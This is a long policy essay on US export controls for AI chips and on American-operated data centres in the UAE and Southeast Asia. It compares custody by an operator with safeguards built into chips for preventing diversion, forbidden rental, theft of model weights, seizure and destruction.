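# American-run data centers abroad as an alternative to safeguards built into AI chips

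## AI chips in foreign data centers: who owns them, who runs them and how control is lost

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. American cloud companies want to install tens of thousands of them in places such as the Gulf states, where governments are eager to have them. The US government can allow this if a trusted American company keeps control of the chips abroad and is accountable for them, or if the chips have built-in safeguards that show where they are or stop them from working without permission. Which approach deserves more trust depends on what can go wrong in a foreign data center and who can prevent it.

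### Chips, clusters and export controls

An AI chip carries out many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, and the H100, designed by the American company Nvidia, is the usual unit of measure in policy debates. Manufacturers put several chips, often eight, in a server, a computer that slides into a rack. Operators connect servers with fast cables to form a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one model. For instance, the Emirati telecom company du has a cluster of around 4,000 GPUs in Dubai that draws 5.1 megawatts, according to Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026).

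In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rules that grew into the present system. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the rules were meant to stop China from acquiring chips and supercomputer parts that would help modernize its military. The controls have never been a total ban, and some have been loosened. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now reviews applications to sell certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them.

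Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the standard reasons why chips are convenient to control. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold the hardware, and anyone can count the operations it performs. Ansari also points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop a forbidden party from renting equivalent computing power, but the controls themselves provide no way to do any of this.

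US rules use a number called total processing performance, or TPP, to define which chips count as advanced. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (990 × 16). Controls apply to any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to some weaker ones, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. TPP can also be added up across chips, so regulators can use it to measure a whole cluster or the part of a cluster that one customer rents.

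### Four roles, and who fills them in the UAE

A data center can be said to belong to any of four parties. The owner of the chips bought them and can sell or move them. The operator runs the machines. Its staff hold the administrator passwords and work the control plane, the software a cloud company uses to create accounts, assign machines and cut off access. The landlord provides the building, with its power supply and cooling. The customer rents computing power over a network and may never visit the country.

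One company can fill all four roles, or four companies can take one each. In January 2025, BIS redesigned its scheme for approving data centers in advance. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the agency wanted to allow for sites where different parties own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the network and use the computing power. Guarding may fall to the landlord at one site and to the operator at another.

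Microsoft's sites in the United Arab Emirates are the best-documented example. Their landlord is Khazna Data Centers, which builds data centers and rents space in them to other companies. Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* (2024) describes it as the region's largest such "wholesale" provider. Khazna dates from 2012, was funded by the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala, and counts the American firm Equinix among its tenants, according to S&P Global (2025). By 2021, the Emirati technology group G42 owned 60 percent of Khazna and the state telecom company e& owned the other 40 percent, according to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

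That paper draws on a late 2024 visit to the UAE, during which its four authors toured a 21-megawatt site and interviewed executives on both sides. They learned that G42 and Khazna were building three more data centers for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. The smaller buildings would each have room for about 15,000 H100s and the large one for 50,000 to 60,000. Much of this rests on what the companies told their visitors, and the UAE government paid the travel costs of some of the delegation, though it had no say in the text. Zawya's *Microsoft and G42 accelerate UAE’s digital future with major data centre expansion* reports that the two companies have since agreed on another 200 megawatts for Microsoft's Azure cloud, again through Khazna, which is consistent with the paper's account.

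Microsoft is the operator. In September 2024 the US government approved chips for the partnership, to go in what Axios' *Scoop* (2024) calls a "Microsoft-operated facility". Microsoft also appears to own the chips. Microsoft (2025) reports that its own export licenses let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s (an older, weaker chip than the H100) in the UAE, and that licenses from September 2025 allow the equivalent of 60,400 more. The company counts more than $4.6 billion of spending on AI and cloud data centers in the country as its own capital expense. Its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the newly licensed chips would go into Microsoft's own data centers (Middle East Online, *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*). Because Khazna put up the building, "own" can only refer to the machines and their operation.

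The customers are Emirati ministries, companies and consumers, who use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as open-source ones. One customer is G42, whose health care company M42 is collecting DNA for a national genome project. M42 had about 700,000 samples at the time of the CSIS visit and generally may not process health data outside the country.

The roles are formally separate but overlap in practice. G42 is the landlord's majority owner and also a customer. Its subsidiary Core42 helps develop the government cloud, which runs on Azure and uses encryption meant to keep foreign governments from reading the data even if they obtain it. Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Smith took a seat on G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser, which links the host government to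 the landlord through G42.

Other arrangements are possible in the UAE. Du is building a large site with Microsoft as its main tenant, which gives Microsoft a landlord outside the G42 group. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025) reports that Smith called Microsoft's license a "first step" that could lead to approvals for other American firms and possibly for G42. If G42 were approved, a single Emirati group could be owner, operator, landlord and customer, with no American company on site.

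### Five ways of losing control

Someone may remove the chips from the data center. This is a form of diversion, the oldest worry of export enforcement, in which goods end up with a person or in a place that the rules forbid. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia sells only some of its chips directly to the final customer. The rest pass through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers, which creates many opportunities for diversion. The paper also describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server builder Super Micro, one of them an executive, for an alleged conspiracy to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors claim that the group had already shipped the real servers and replaced them with non-working dummies that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. If that is true,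 an inspector who only counted servers would have found none missing. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

A customer barred from buying the chips may rent them in a foreign data center instead. For several years, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips seemed free to rent them by the hour in third countries, and imports into Southeast Asia soared, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited this since 2023. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 addresses the practice explicitly. It requires an export license (government permission to ship a controlled item) when a company knows that chips are going to a data center that gives Chinese and certain other companies access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's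 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. One of Khazna's 30-megawatt buildings, with 15,000 H100s, would hold about 237 million TPP, so a customer could cross the threshold by renting about a twentieth of the building. Because the chips stay in place, counting serial numbers would not reveal the rental.

Models or data can be stolen even if the hardware stays in place. A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers it acquired in training. A thief who copies the file can run the model on other chips, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. The CSIS paper singles out this risk for sites abroad. It judges the security measures described to CSIS plausible and in line with ordinary commercial practice, which protects mainly against criminals and privacy breaches. Citing work by RAND, it warns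 that protecting valuable weights against a state requires much more than AI companies or cloud providers now achieve, in the United States as well as in the UAE.

The host government could seize the site by decree or with soldiers, or more quietly by ordering the landlord to change the locks and local staff to share what they know. It would then hold a working cluster and its power supply, though it might lack the passwords and software needed to use it. Physically taking the site is easier if the landlord has close ties to the state. Khazna has such ties through its ownership, but they are not evidence that the UAE plans a seizure.

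Finally, the site may be destroyed. Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, said that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE during the regional conflict of 2026, damaging the structures and disrupting their power, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). A Khazna executive told the same newspaper that all of his company's data centers had kept running, though Khazna leases out data center space and has a commercial interest in saying so. Unlike the other losses, destruction can deprive the American company and its customers of computing power without giving any to a rival.

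### A company's promise and a device's property

Four measures address different ways of losing control of exported chips, though none can stop a drone attack. Under operator custody, an approved company keeps physical and administrative control of the chips for as long as they are in use. Having someone accountable in charge at all times is meant to prevent theft, forbidden rentals and copying. Attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or configuration, is meant to prevent a substitute or altered chip from passing as genuine. Location verification, which usually measures how fast a chip answers a server at a known place, is meant to prevent anyone from moving the chip to another country unnoticed. A usage license, a signed and expiring permission that a chip would need to keep running at full performance, is meant to prevent anyone who seizes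 or steals the chip from getting lasting use out of it.

Supporters of American custody and supporters of chip safeguards disagree mostly because custody is a promise by a company subject to US law, while a safeguard is built into the chip.

A company can promise the government almost any safeguard, including ones that a chip could not enforce unaided. Microsoft's 2024 license required it to keep staff from China and other countries under US arms embargoes out of the facility, and barred the use of the chips to train models for people from those countries, according to Axios. Enforcing those rules requires someone to find out who a visitor works for or who owns a customer. How well a promise works also depends on the company's willingness and ability to keep it, and on the government's power to punish a breach. American courts can reach an American cloud company's headquarters, executives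 and government contracts. The government has much less leverage after an ordinary sale. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what resellers later do with the chips unless they know of a planned diversion. Foreign resellers are themselves liable under US law, but prosecutors need an extradition to arrest one.

A safeguard built into a chip does not depend on the holder's good faith, and it stays with the chip even if the chip is smuggled. However, it does only what its designers foresaw, and an owner with time and a laboratory can attack it. Ansari therefore argues for hardware on which tampering leaves visible traces, and regards absolute tamper-proofing as the wrong standard. People are also still needed to run the servers that time a chip's responses, and to act when a response is late or missing. Avellar and Grunewald say of every method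 they review that it detects violations, but an agency with investigators still has to act on them.

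## How US export rules came to prefer American operators, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began letting data center companies from most of the world apply for standing permission to receive AI chips. Officials were to judge applicants largely on how they would secure the chips. BIS repealed the program in November 2026. Companies with an American parent can now receive the same chips without an export license in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, and eight American companies can do so in the UAE.

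BIS first used a company's nationality to restrict who could buy advanced chips. Its October 2023 rules required an export license for advanced chips going to several groups of countries, one of which included the UAE. They also required a license for chips going anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (from here on, "embargoed countries" includes Macau). The same applied if the company's ultimate parent, the firm at the top of its chain of ownership, was headquartered there. Without this requirement, a Chinese company could have bought chips through a subsidiary in a country outside the controls. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites credible public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in this way.

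### Standing permission for secure sites

On October 2, 2024, BIS extended its validated end user program to data centers. The program lets suppliers ship controlled goods to companies that the US government has approved in advance, without a separate export license for each shipment. It had previously applied only to China and India. The new rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), covered data centers in every country where advanced chips needed an export license, except embargoed countries. An approved data center could receive chips and almost any other controlled equipment it needed.

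An applicant had to name its current and potential customers, disclose dealings with companies on US blacklists and describe its security plans. Officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would then review the application together and consider whether the host country had given assurances about the safe use of the technology. The company's national government, not the company, had to approach the Commerce and State departments about these assurances.

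After approval, the company had to let US officials inspect the site, and it had to report twice a year on its stock of chips, their use and its customers. It could move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

None of the published criteria required an American parent company, so G42 could have applied for a site in Abu Dhabi on the same terms as Microsoft. But officials had a lot of discretion. BIS would tailor the conditions to each applicant, and a company with excellent security could still fail if its government did not give the assurances.

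### Quotas under the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published a much broader scheme, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with several exemptions. BIS reasoned that some risk of theft or diversion remained even when an approved company ran a site in an allied country. It also expected American developers to need large clusters abroad, and foreign companies to find uses for AI that American ones would miss.

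The rule favored 18 places besides the United States: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. BIS chose them because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. A company whose headquarters and site were both in these places could generally buy chips without an export license, once it certified that it would not pass them on to forbidden users. BIS left its strict rules for the embargoed countries unchanged. For the rest of the world, including the UAE, it offered four routes to obtaining chips.

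| Route into other countries | Who could use it | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any buyer without an embargoed parent | 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary export licenses | Buyers without validated status | 790 million TPP for each country through 2027 | About 50,000 |
| National validated end user | A company from any country that was not embargoed | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, for each company in each country | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
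| Universal validated end user | A company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States or a favored country | A share of the company's own computing power | Depended on the company |

Universal status gave a company one authorization for data centers anywhere except the embargoed countries. In exchange, the company could put no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and the favored countries, and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least 50 percent of theirs in the United States. BIS counted all the computing power owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

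An American company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could place up to 500,000 of them outside the United States, but at most 250,000 outside the favored countries and at most 70,000 in the UAE. Because the limits were percentages of its total, it could place more in the UAE by first expanding at home. To fill Khazna's planned 100-megawatt building under the 7 percent limit, Microsoft would have needed between about 710,000 and 860,000 H100s in total.

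National status carried fixed quotas instead. BIS set them so that a company's cluster in one country would be about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. An Emirati company with this status could have had about 100,000 H100s in the UAE by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. An American company with universal status would have needed about 4.6 million worldwide before it could put 320,000 there. The American company could therefore have a smaller quota in a given country, but it had the advantage of not needing a new authorization for each one. It still had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new data center.

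BIS counted nationality in a company's favor when granting universal status, but the status was open to Japanese, German and other allied companies as well as American ones. Applicants for either kind of validated status, including American ones, had to commit to security measures and go through a review by several agencies. The owner of the chips had to apply, and if a different company operated them, it needed authorization too. If G42 had owned the chips and Microsoft had run them, for example, both would have needed approval.

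BIS could as much as double a country's allocation for ordinary export licenses if its government promised to protect the chips. For the UAE, that would have meant up to 100,000 H100s rather than 50,000.

### Exports without a general rule

The quotas never constrained anyone. Companies were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025, but on May 13 the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and US allies had protested against the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS promised a replacement but left the rule's text in the regulations for another 18 months.

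In the meantime BIS returned to the geographic scope it had used in 2023. It explains in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* that it was enforcing the license requirement only for certain country groups and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in embargoed countries. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for those companies to a different section of the regulations, and exporters asked whether it was still in force, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On May 31, 2026, more than a year after BIS had stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that a company with a parent in an embargoed country needs an export license even if the company itself is located elsewhere.

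Meanwhile, the United States conducted its Gulf policy through agreements with individual governments and companies. In May 2025, it agreed with the UAE on a framework for cooperation on AI and semiconductors. In September, the Commerce Department granted Microsoft licenses to export the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s to the UAE, bringing the company's total there to 81,900.

This total was modest compared with the abandoned quotas. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the total comes to about 409 million TPP, or roughly 26,000 H100s. That is about half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed all buyers with ordinary export licenses to install in the UAE through 2027. As a universal validated end user, Microsoft could have installed the same amount if it owned at least 370,000 H100s or their equivalent worldwide. The government now set the amount and the conditions in individual export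 licenses, which outsiders know about mainly from Microsoft and the press, rather than through a published formula that also applied to Microsoft's competitors.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department still allowed chip exports to companies without an American parent. It authorized G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a much newer model than the H100, if they met security and reporting requirements.

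### The UAE list of July 2026

A BIS rule of July 10, 2026 moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries for export control purposes. BIS cited close military and commercial ties, the UAE's controls on sensitive trade and its help in a recent US military operation. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the country. The new status applies well beyond chips, easing exports of some military equipment, satellites and industrial goods.

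BIS kept an export license requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempted recipients on a list. Without the requirement, almost anyone in the UAE could have bought the chips freely, because the country had just left the groups for which BIS was enforcing it. The company that finally receives the chips and every end user must be on the list, but a purchaser or intermediary need not be. Under this wording, a landlord such as Khazna needs no approval unless it also receives or uses the chips.

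Eight American companies are on the list: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their subsidiaries qualify automatically. So do Emirati government agencies, including the defense ministry and armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. The list also includes two Emirati companies, G42 (with its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42.

The Emirati companies' approval expires on April 6, 2027, after 270 days. BIS writes that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again. Becoming American may not be enough, since under the regulation the approval lapses on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The approval of the eight American companies has no expiry date.

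The rule does not define what it means to become a US company. Elsewhere in the chip controls, BIS looks at where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If it used the same test here, G42 could qualify by moving its headquarters to the United States or by coming under an American parent, while the same employees kept running the same machines in Abu Dhabi. American courts would gain more power over its management, but the chips would be no harder to steal.

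BIS still requires an American cloud company that is not among the eight to apply for a place on the list, just as an Emirati company must. The Commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which took part in reviews under the 2024 program, have no stated role. An existing relationship with the US government can also help a company without an American parent. For example, BIS says it intends to look favorably on applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

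The rule's exemption does not require companies already on the list to accept a quota, security plan or site inspection when they buy chips, though a company could have accepted such duties in a separate agreement with the government. Other export controls still apply, including those on forbidden customers and uses.

### An American parent as an exemption

BIS extended the preference to five more countries in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule released on November 15 and in force since November 19. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

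In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. It is unusual for an agency to announce its own rule by saying that others wrote it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule, though the release does not mention a dispute.

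Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a license. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce secretary can add others. The requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports.

A Malaysian subsidiary of Microsoft can therefore receive chips without an export license, unless the exporter knows that the site will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A Japanese cloud company operating in Malaysia needs a license. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, both companies could have applied for universal status, and each would have had to convince the government that its security was adequate. Now Microsoft's subsidiary is exempt because of its parent company, regardless of who owns or guards the building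 or maintains the servers.

The exporter's reports are due every month. As Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, sets out in *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), they must identify:

- each party to the sale, its role, and the headquarters of the recipient's and end user's parents
- the final destination, and any end user other than the recipient
- the product, its control classification, its TPP and the quantity
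- the date of each shipment or transfer.

BIS can use this information to add up how much computing power American companies are installing in a country such as Malaysia, and to check that a recipient has an American parent. But the exporter writes the reports, and they describe the sale. Under the 2024 program, the data center itself reported twice a year on the chips it still had, what it was doing with them and who was renting them. If someone removed 500 chips from a Malaysian site six months after delivery, the exporter's earlier reports would not show it.

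BIS has also changed what it asks of the countries that host data centers. In 2024, it wanted assurances from the host government before approving a site. In the November rule, it instead warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new export license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

The exemption for American parents does not apply everywhere. As A&O Shearman explains in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the rule also restores the export license requirement for three country groups, except for trusted countries within them, and keeps the UAE's separate arrangements. One of these groups covers countries that BIS lists over missile technology concerns, and the UAE belonged to it until July. An American company that builds a data center in such a country still needs an export license, though BIS presumes it will approve the application.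 In Germany or Japan, most buyers need no export license, whether or not their parent is American. An American parent thus makes a formal difference only in the five newly controlled countries and, for the companies on the list, in the UAE.

If G42 loses its place on the list at the April 2027 deadline, the same presumption of approval would apply to it. Its suppliers could apply for export licenses and expect to get them, unless the policy changes. Getting chips would be slower and less certain, but G42 would not necessarily lose access to them. A&O Shearman reports no such presumption for the five new countries, where BIS decides case by case, so a company in Singapore faces a less certain outcome than one in the UAE.

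The November rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the limits on how much of its computing power an American company could place abroad. It also abolished the validated end user program for data centers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But BIS kept worldwide US jurisdiction over advanced chips made in other countries with American technology, according to Morrison Foerster. Factories in Taiwan and elsewhere abroad make most of these chips, and the United States could not control their sale as easily without that jurisdiction.

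Without the program, a Malaysian cloud company cannot seek standing approval, however well it guards its chips. Its suppliers must apply for export licenses. Greenberg Traurig reports that BIS will consider how effective Malaysia's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. BIS can still attach security conditions to a license, but the company cannot improve Malaysia's export controls by improving its own security. Its American competitor does not have to apply.

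## The case for relying on American operators

American cloud companies and their supporters in government argue that an American-run data center can be trusted because a company such as Microsoft still controls its chips after delivery and must answer for them to the US government. A manufacturer that sells chips to a foreign owner has little say in what happens to them afterward.

### What Microsoft and US officials proposed

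Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025, five days before BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In *Winning the AI race*, Smith (2025) supported "qualitative standards for secure datacenter deployments" but objected to fixed limits on the number of chips. At the hearing he also asked the government to allow exports to data centers run by trusted providers that met physical and cybersecurity standards, according to a summary by Tiber Creek Group (2025).

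In July, Smith recommended the UAE agreement as a template, with "a trusted cloud, a trusted data center" and American companies working with local partners. He added that foreign companies like G42 should be able to qualify too, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025). Microsoft owns part of G42, so it would also benefit from that.

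US officials put more weight on the operator's nationality. When the US and the UAE unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that "American companies will operate the data centers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). He also wrote on X that the US government would authorize advanced data centers abroad only if they worked with operators and cloud providers it had approved. His examples, listed in The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025), were all American: Google, Microsoft, Oracle, xAI, OpenAI and AWS.

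Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, expected American companies to run, host and maintain the vast majority of the GPUs, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025). Smaller American cloud companies could take part if they accepted the security protocols. Krishnan also described physical checks on every GPU shipped and controls on remote access, so he was not relying only on the operators' nationality.

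Both men had a commercial aim too. Krishnan hoped that countries would become as dependent on American AI as offices once became on Windows. Smith warned that China could repeat the success of Huawei, which used subsidized prices to build up its telecom business in developing countries. But selling Nvidia chips directly to G42 would also spread American technology, even if American cloud companies won fewer customers. The argument for insisting on an American operator therefore depends mostly on security.

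Some independent analysts at least partly accepted the security argument. Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, thought large-scale diversion from the UAE was unlikely because American companies would run or use most of the computing power. They reported a planned quota of 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, of which G42 would keep a fifth. The CSIS paper recommended supporting projects led by Microsoft but staying cautious about the UAE's broader plans. G42 wanted to build 10 to 100 times as much capacity as its agreement with Microsoft covered, and hinted that it might find other partners if Microsoft could not fill the buildings fast enough.

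### One server, from purchase to disposal

Suppose Microsoft buys a server with eight H100s for Khazna's 100-megawatt building in the emirate of Ajman. The building is designed with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. If it held 50,000 to 60,000 H100s, as CSIS estimates, each hall would contain about 310 to 375 such servers. A large cloud company would ordinarily track one such server as follows.

When Microsoft buys a server, it orders from the manufacturer or a server builder rather than through a chain of resellers. It knows the model, the price and the serial numbers of the parts. Because it intends to use the server, it will notice if the delivery never arrives. Smugglers typically rely on a buyer who is complicit or does not care where the goods go.

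On delivery, staff compare the serial numbers on the crate with the order. Microsoft cannot prevent thefts from trucks, but it can report a loss within days and give investigators the serial numbers to look for.

During installation, technicians put the server in a rack and connect it to the network. Microsoft's software identifies the machine, installs an operating system on it and adds it to the control plane so that customers can use it. A dummy server with a copied serial-number sticker would fail at this stage because it could not do any work.

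This is better evidence than would come from the inspection described by David Sacks, who helped negotiate the Gulf agreements for the White House. Sacks pointed out that AI supercomputers are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, and said an auditor could "just visit the data center and count server racks". A critical essay, ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, replied that someone could swap the chips for dummies and leave the racks in place. An operator running the servers every day would notice the swap, but the US government would still depend on the operator to report it unless an auditor could confirm the operator's records.

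When a customer opens an account, Microsoft checks its identity, payment details and ownership before assigning it machines. Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company can rent about 95 of these servers before the data center's suppliers need an export license. National Law Review explains that the limit applies to the total across data centers that share work, so the company could exceed it by renting 50 servers in Ajman and 50 at a linked site. Microsoft could add up the two rentals, while Khazna, as the landlord, would have no reason to know about either.

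A supplier selling to a foreign data center has to ask the data center for this information. If the data center refuses, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to the law firm Katten in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Microsoft, by contrast, already has its own customer records. But records can be misleading if a customer is acting for someone else. Patel and colleagues say, for example, that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made most of the processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips through orders from another company, Sophgo.

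Microsoft can monitor which account is using the server, how much power the server draws and how much data leaves it. Patel and colleagues recommend limiting the speed of any connection through which model weights could leave, and watching for sudden increases in outgoing data.

Microsoft may not be able to see what the customer is computing. It might know that an Emirati ministry had used 200 servers all night, but not why. One purpose of Core42's encryption is to keep data from US authorities, who can use the CLOUD Act to demand data that American providers hold abroad. If Microsoft could read the data, the authorities could order it to hand over a readable copy.

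Repair is one of the few legitimate reasons to take a chip out of its rack, so a dishonest technician could remove a working GPU by reporting it as broken. Microsoft can record the serial numbers of the removed GPU and its replacement, but the records help only if someone checks that the removed one reaches the manufacturer or a shredder.

**Disposal.** An old server can still be subject to export controls. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, is still above the TPP threshold. US export rules also cover transfers within a country, so Microsoft could not simply auction its old A100s in Dubai. It could move them to another of its sites, ship them home or destroy them. It should remain responsible for the chips until it has done one of these.

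A foreign owner could keep the same records and take the same precautions. Supporters of American operators believe that an American company is more likely to do so, and that the US government can do more about it if the company doesn't.

### Cutting off a customer from another country

An operator can also remotely stop someone from using its chips. If Microsoft learns that a customer in Abu Dhabi is secretly working for a Chinese company, an administrator in the United States can suspend the account. The control plane then stops the customer's jobs, rejects its passwords and frees the servers for others. Microsoft does not need help from the landlord or an Emirati court. If G42 owned and ran the servers, the US government would have to persuade G42 or the UAE to act.

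Microsoft can remotely cut off access to its cloud service only if the control plane can still reach the servers and no one on site can reverse its commands. Cutting off access does not disable the chips. An H100 can run without Microsoft's authorization, so someone who seized the server could try to install other software on it.

American cloud services are also less attractive to some of the governments that Smith wants to win over because their operators can cut off customers remotely. He told the Senate that countries need "sustained and uninterrupted access" to American AI. But Microsoft can shut out an Emirati ministry on Washington's orders as easily as it can shut out a Chinese front company. One Emirati official told the CSIS visitors that the UAE needed the United States to be a stable partner. Another, Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, said publicly that his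 country was building AI platforms that it would own and control. Other governments would have more reason to build their own platforms each time the United States used this power.

### What American courts can reach

Microsoft's headquarters and executives are within reach of American courts, and the company has far more to lose in the United States than in the UAE. According to Smith, it planned to spend more than $80 billion on AI infrastructure in its 2025 fiscal year, over half of it in the United States. Microsoft put its capital spending on data centers in the UAE at $4.6 billion for 2023 through 2025.

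The government can also withhold future chips. Smith told Semafor that Microsoft was close to running out of computing capacity in the UAE when its export licenses arrived in September 2025. A company in that position has a strong reason to satisfy the officials who will decide its next application. BIS gave up some of this leverage in July 2026, when it put Microsoft on the UAE list with no expiry date. To withhold chips now, it would have to take the company off the list or impose another restriction.

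G42 is also within the reach of American courts. Its subsidiary Core42 runs a 10-megawatt data center in Texas and has a 70-megawatt campus in New York, according to Patel and colleagues. G42 also wants to keep buying American chips. But its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, and its chief executive, Peng Xiao, gave up his US citizenship to become Emirati. The United States could punish G42 by targeting its American business, but it would find it harder to compel the people in charge to testify or hand over records.

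American ownership does not give the US government similar power over everyone who works at a site. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, of 40 nationalities. A US court can demand documents from their employer, but people in Abu Dhabi are also subject to Emirati law, and a technician who steals a chip may never enter the United States.

### No need for new chips

The US government can rely on an American operator without waiting for Nvidia to redesign its products. Microsoft had a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s in the UAE before September 2025, and the conditions of its export licenses could apply to all of them.

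Supervising a few large operators would be easier than finding thousands of chip owners, an important advantage when officials were looking for ways to prevent diversion. In October 2023, BIS asked the industry about building controls into chips, and the response was lukewarm, according to Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant interviewed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*. Goodrich argued that without such controls, the government would need to know at all times where chips were going. He thought only a scheme like the AI Diffusion Rule could provide that information, though he was unsure whether the Commerce Department could run it.

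The government can also change an operator's duties after the chips are in place. Under the November 2026 rule, for instance, a data center that starts renting too much computing power to Chinese companies may need new authorization even for chips it already has.

An American company can control only the chips in its possession. If a Malaysian reseller has already sold H100s to an unknown buyer, Microsoft's records of its own servers will not help anyone find those chips. The United States would need help from the Malaysian authorities or a safeguard built into the chips.

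When an American operator has the chips, the US government should always be able to ask one company where they are, who is using them and what happened to any that are missing. The company should be able to stop a customer's access and should face penalties if it breaks the rules. Theft, secret rentals and copying would still be possible. The value of this arrangement also depends on whether outsiders can check the company's answers and whether the company is willing to turn away customers who pay well.

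### Full operation, leased space and joint operation

One objection is that a local company may own a data center in Abu Dhabi, guard it and employ its technicians, even if the operator is headquartered in the United States. Whether American operation provides real control depends on how the companies divide the work, which they can do in three broad ways.

| | Full operation | Leased space | Joint operation |
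|---|---|---|---|
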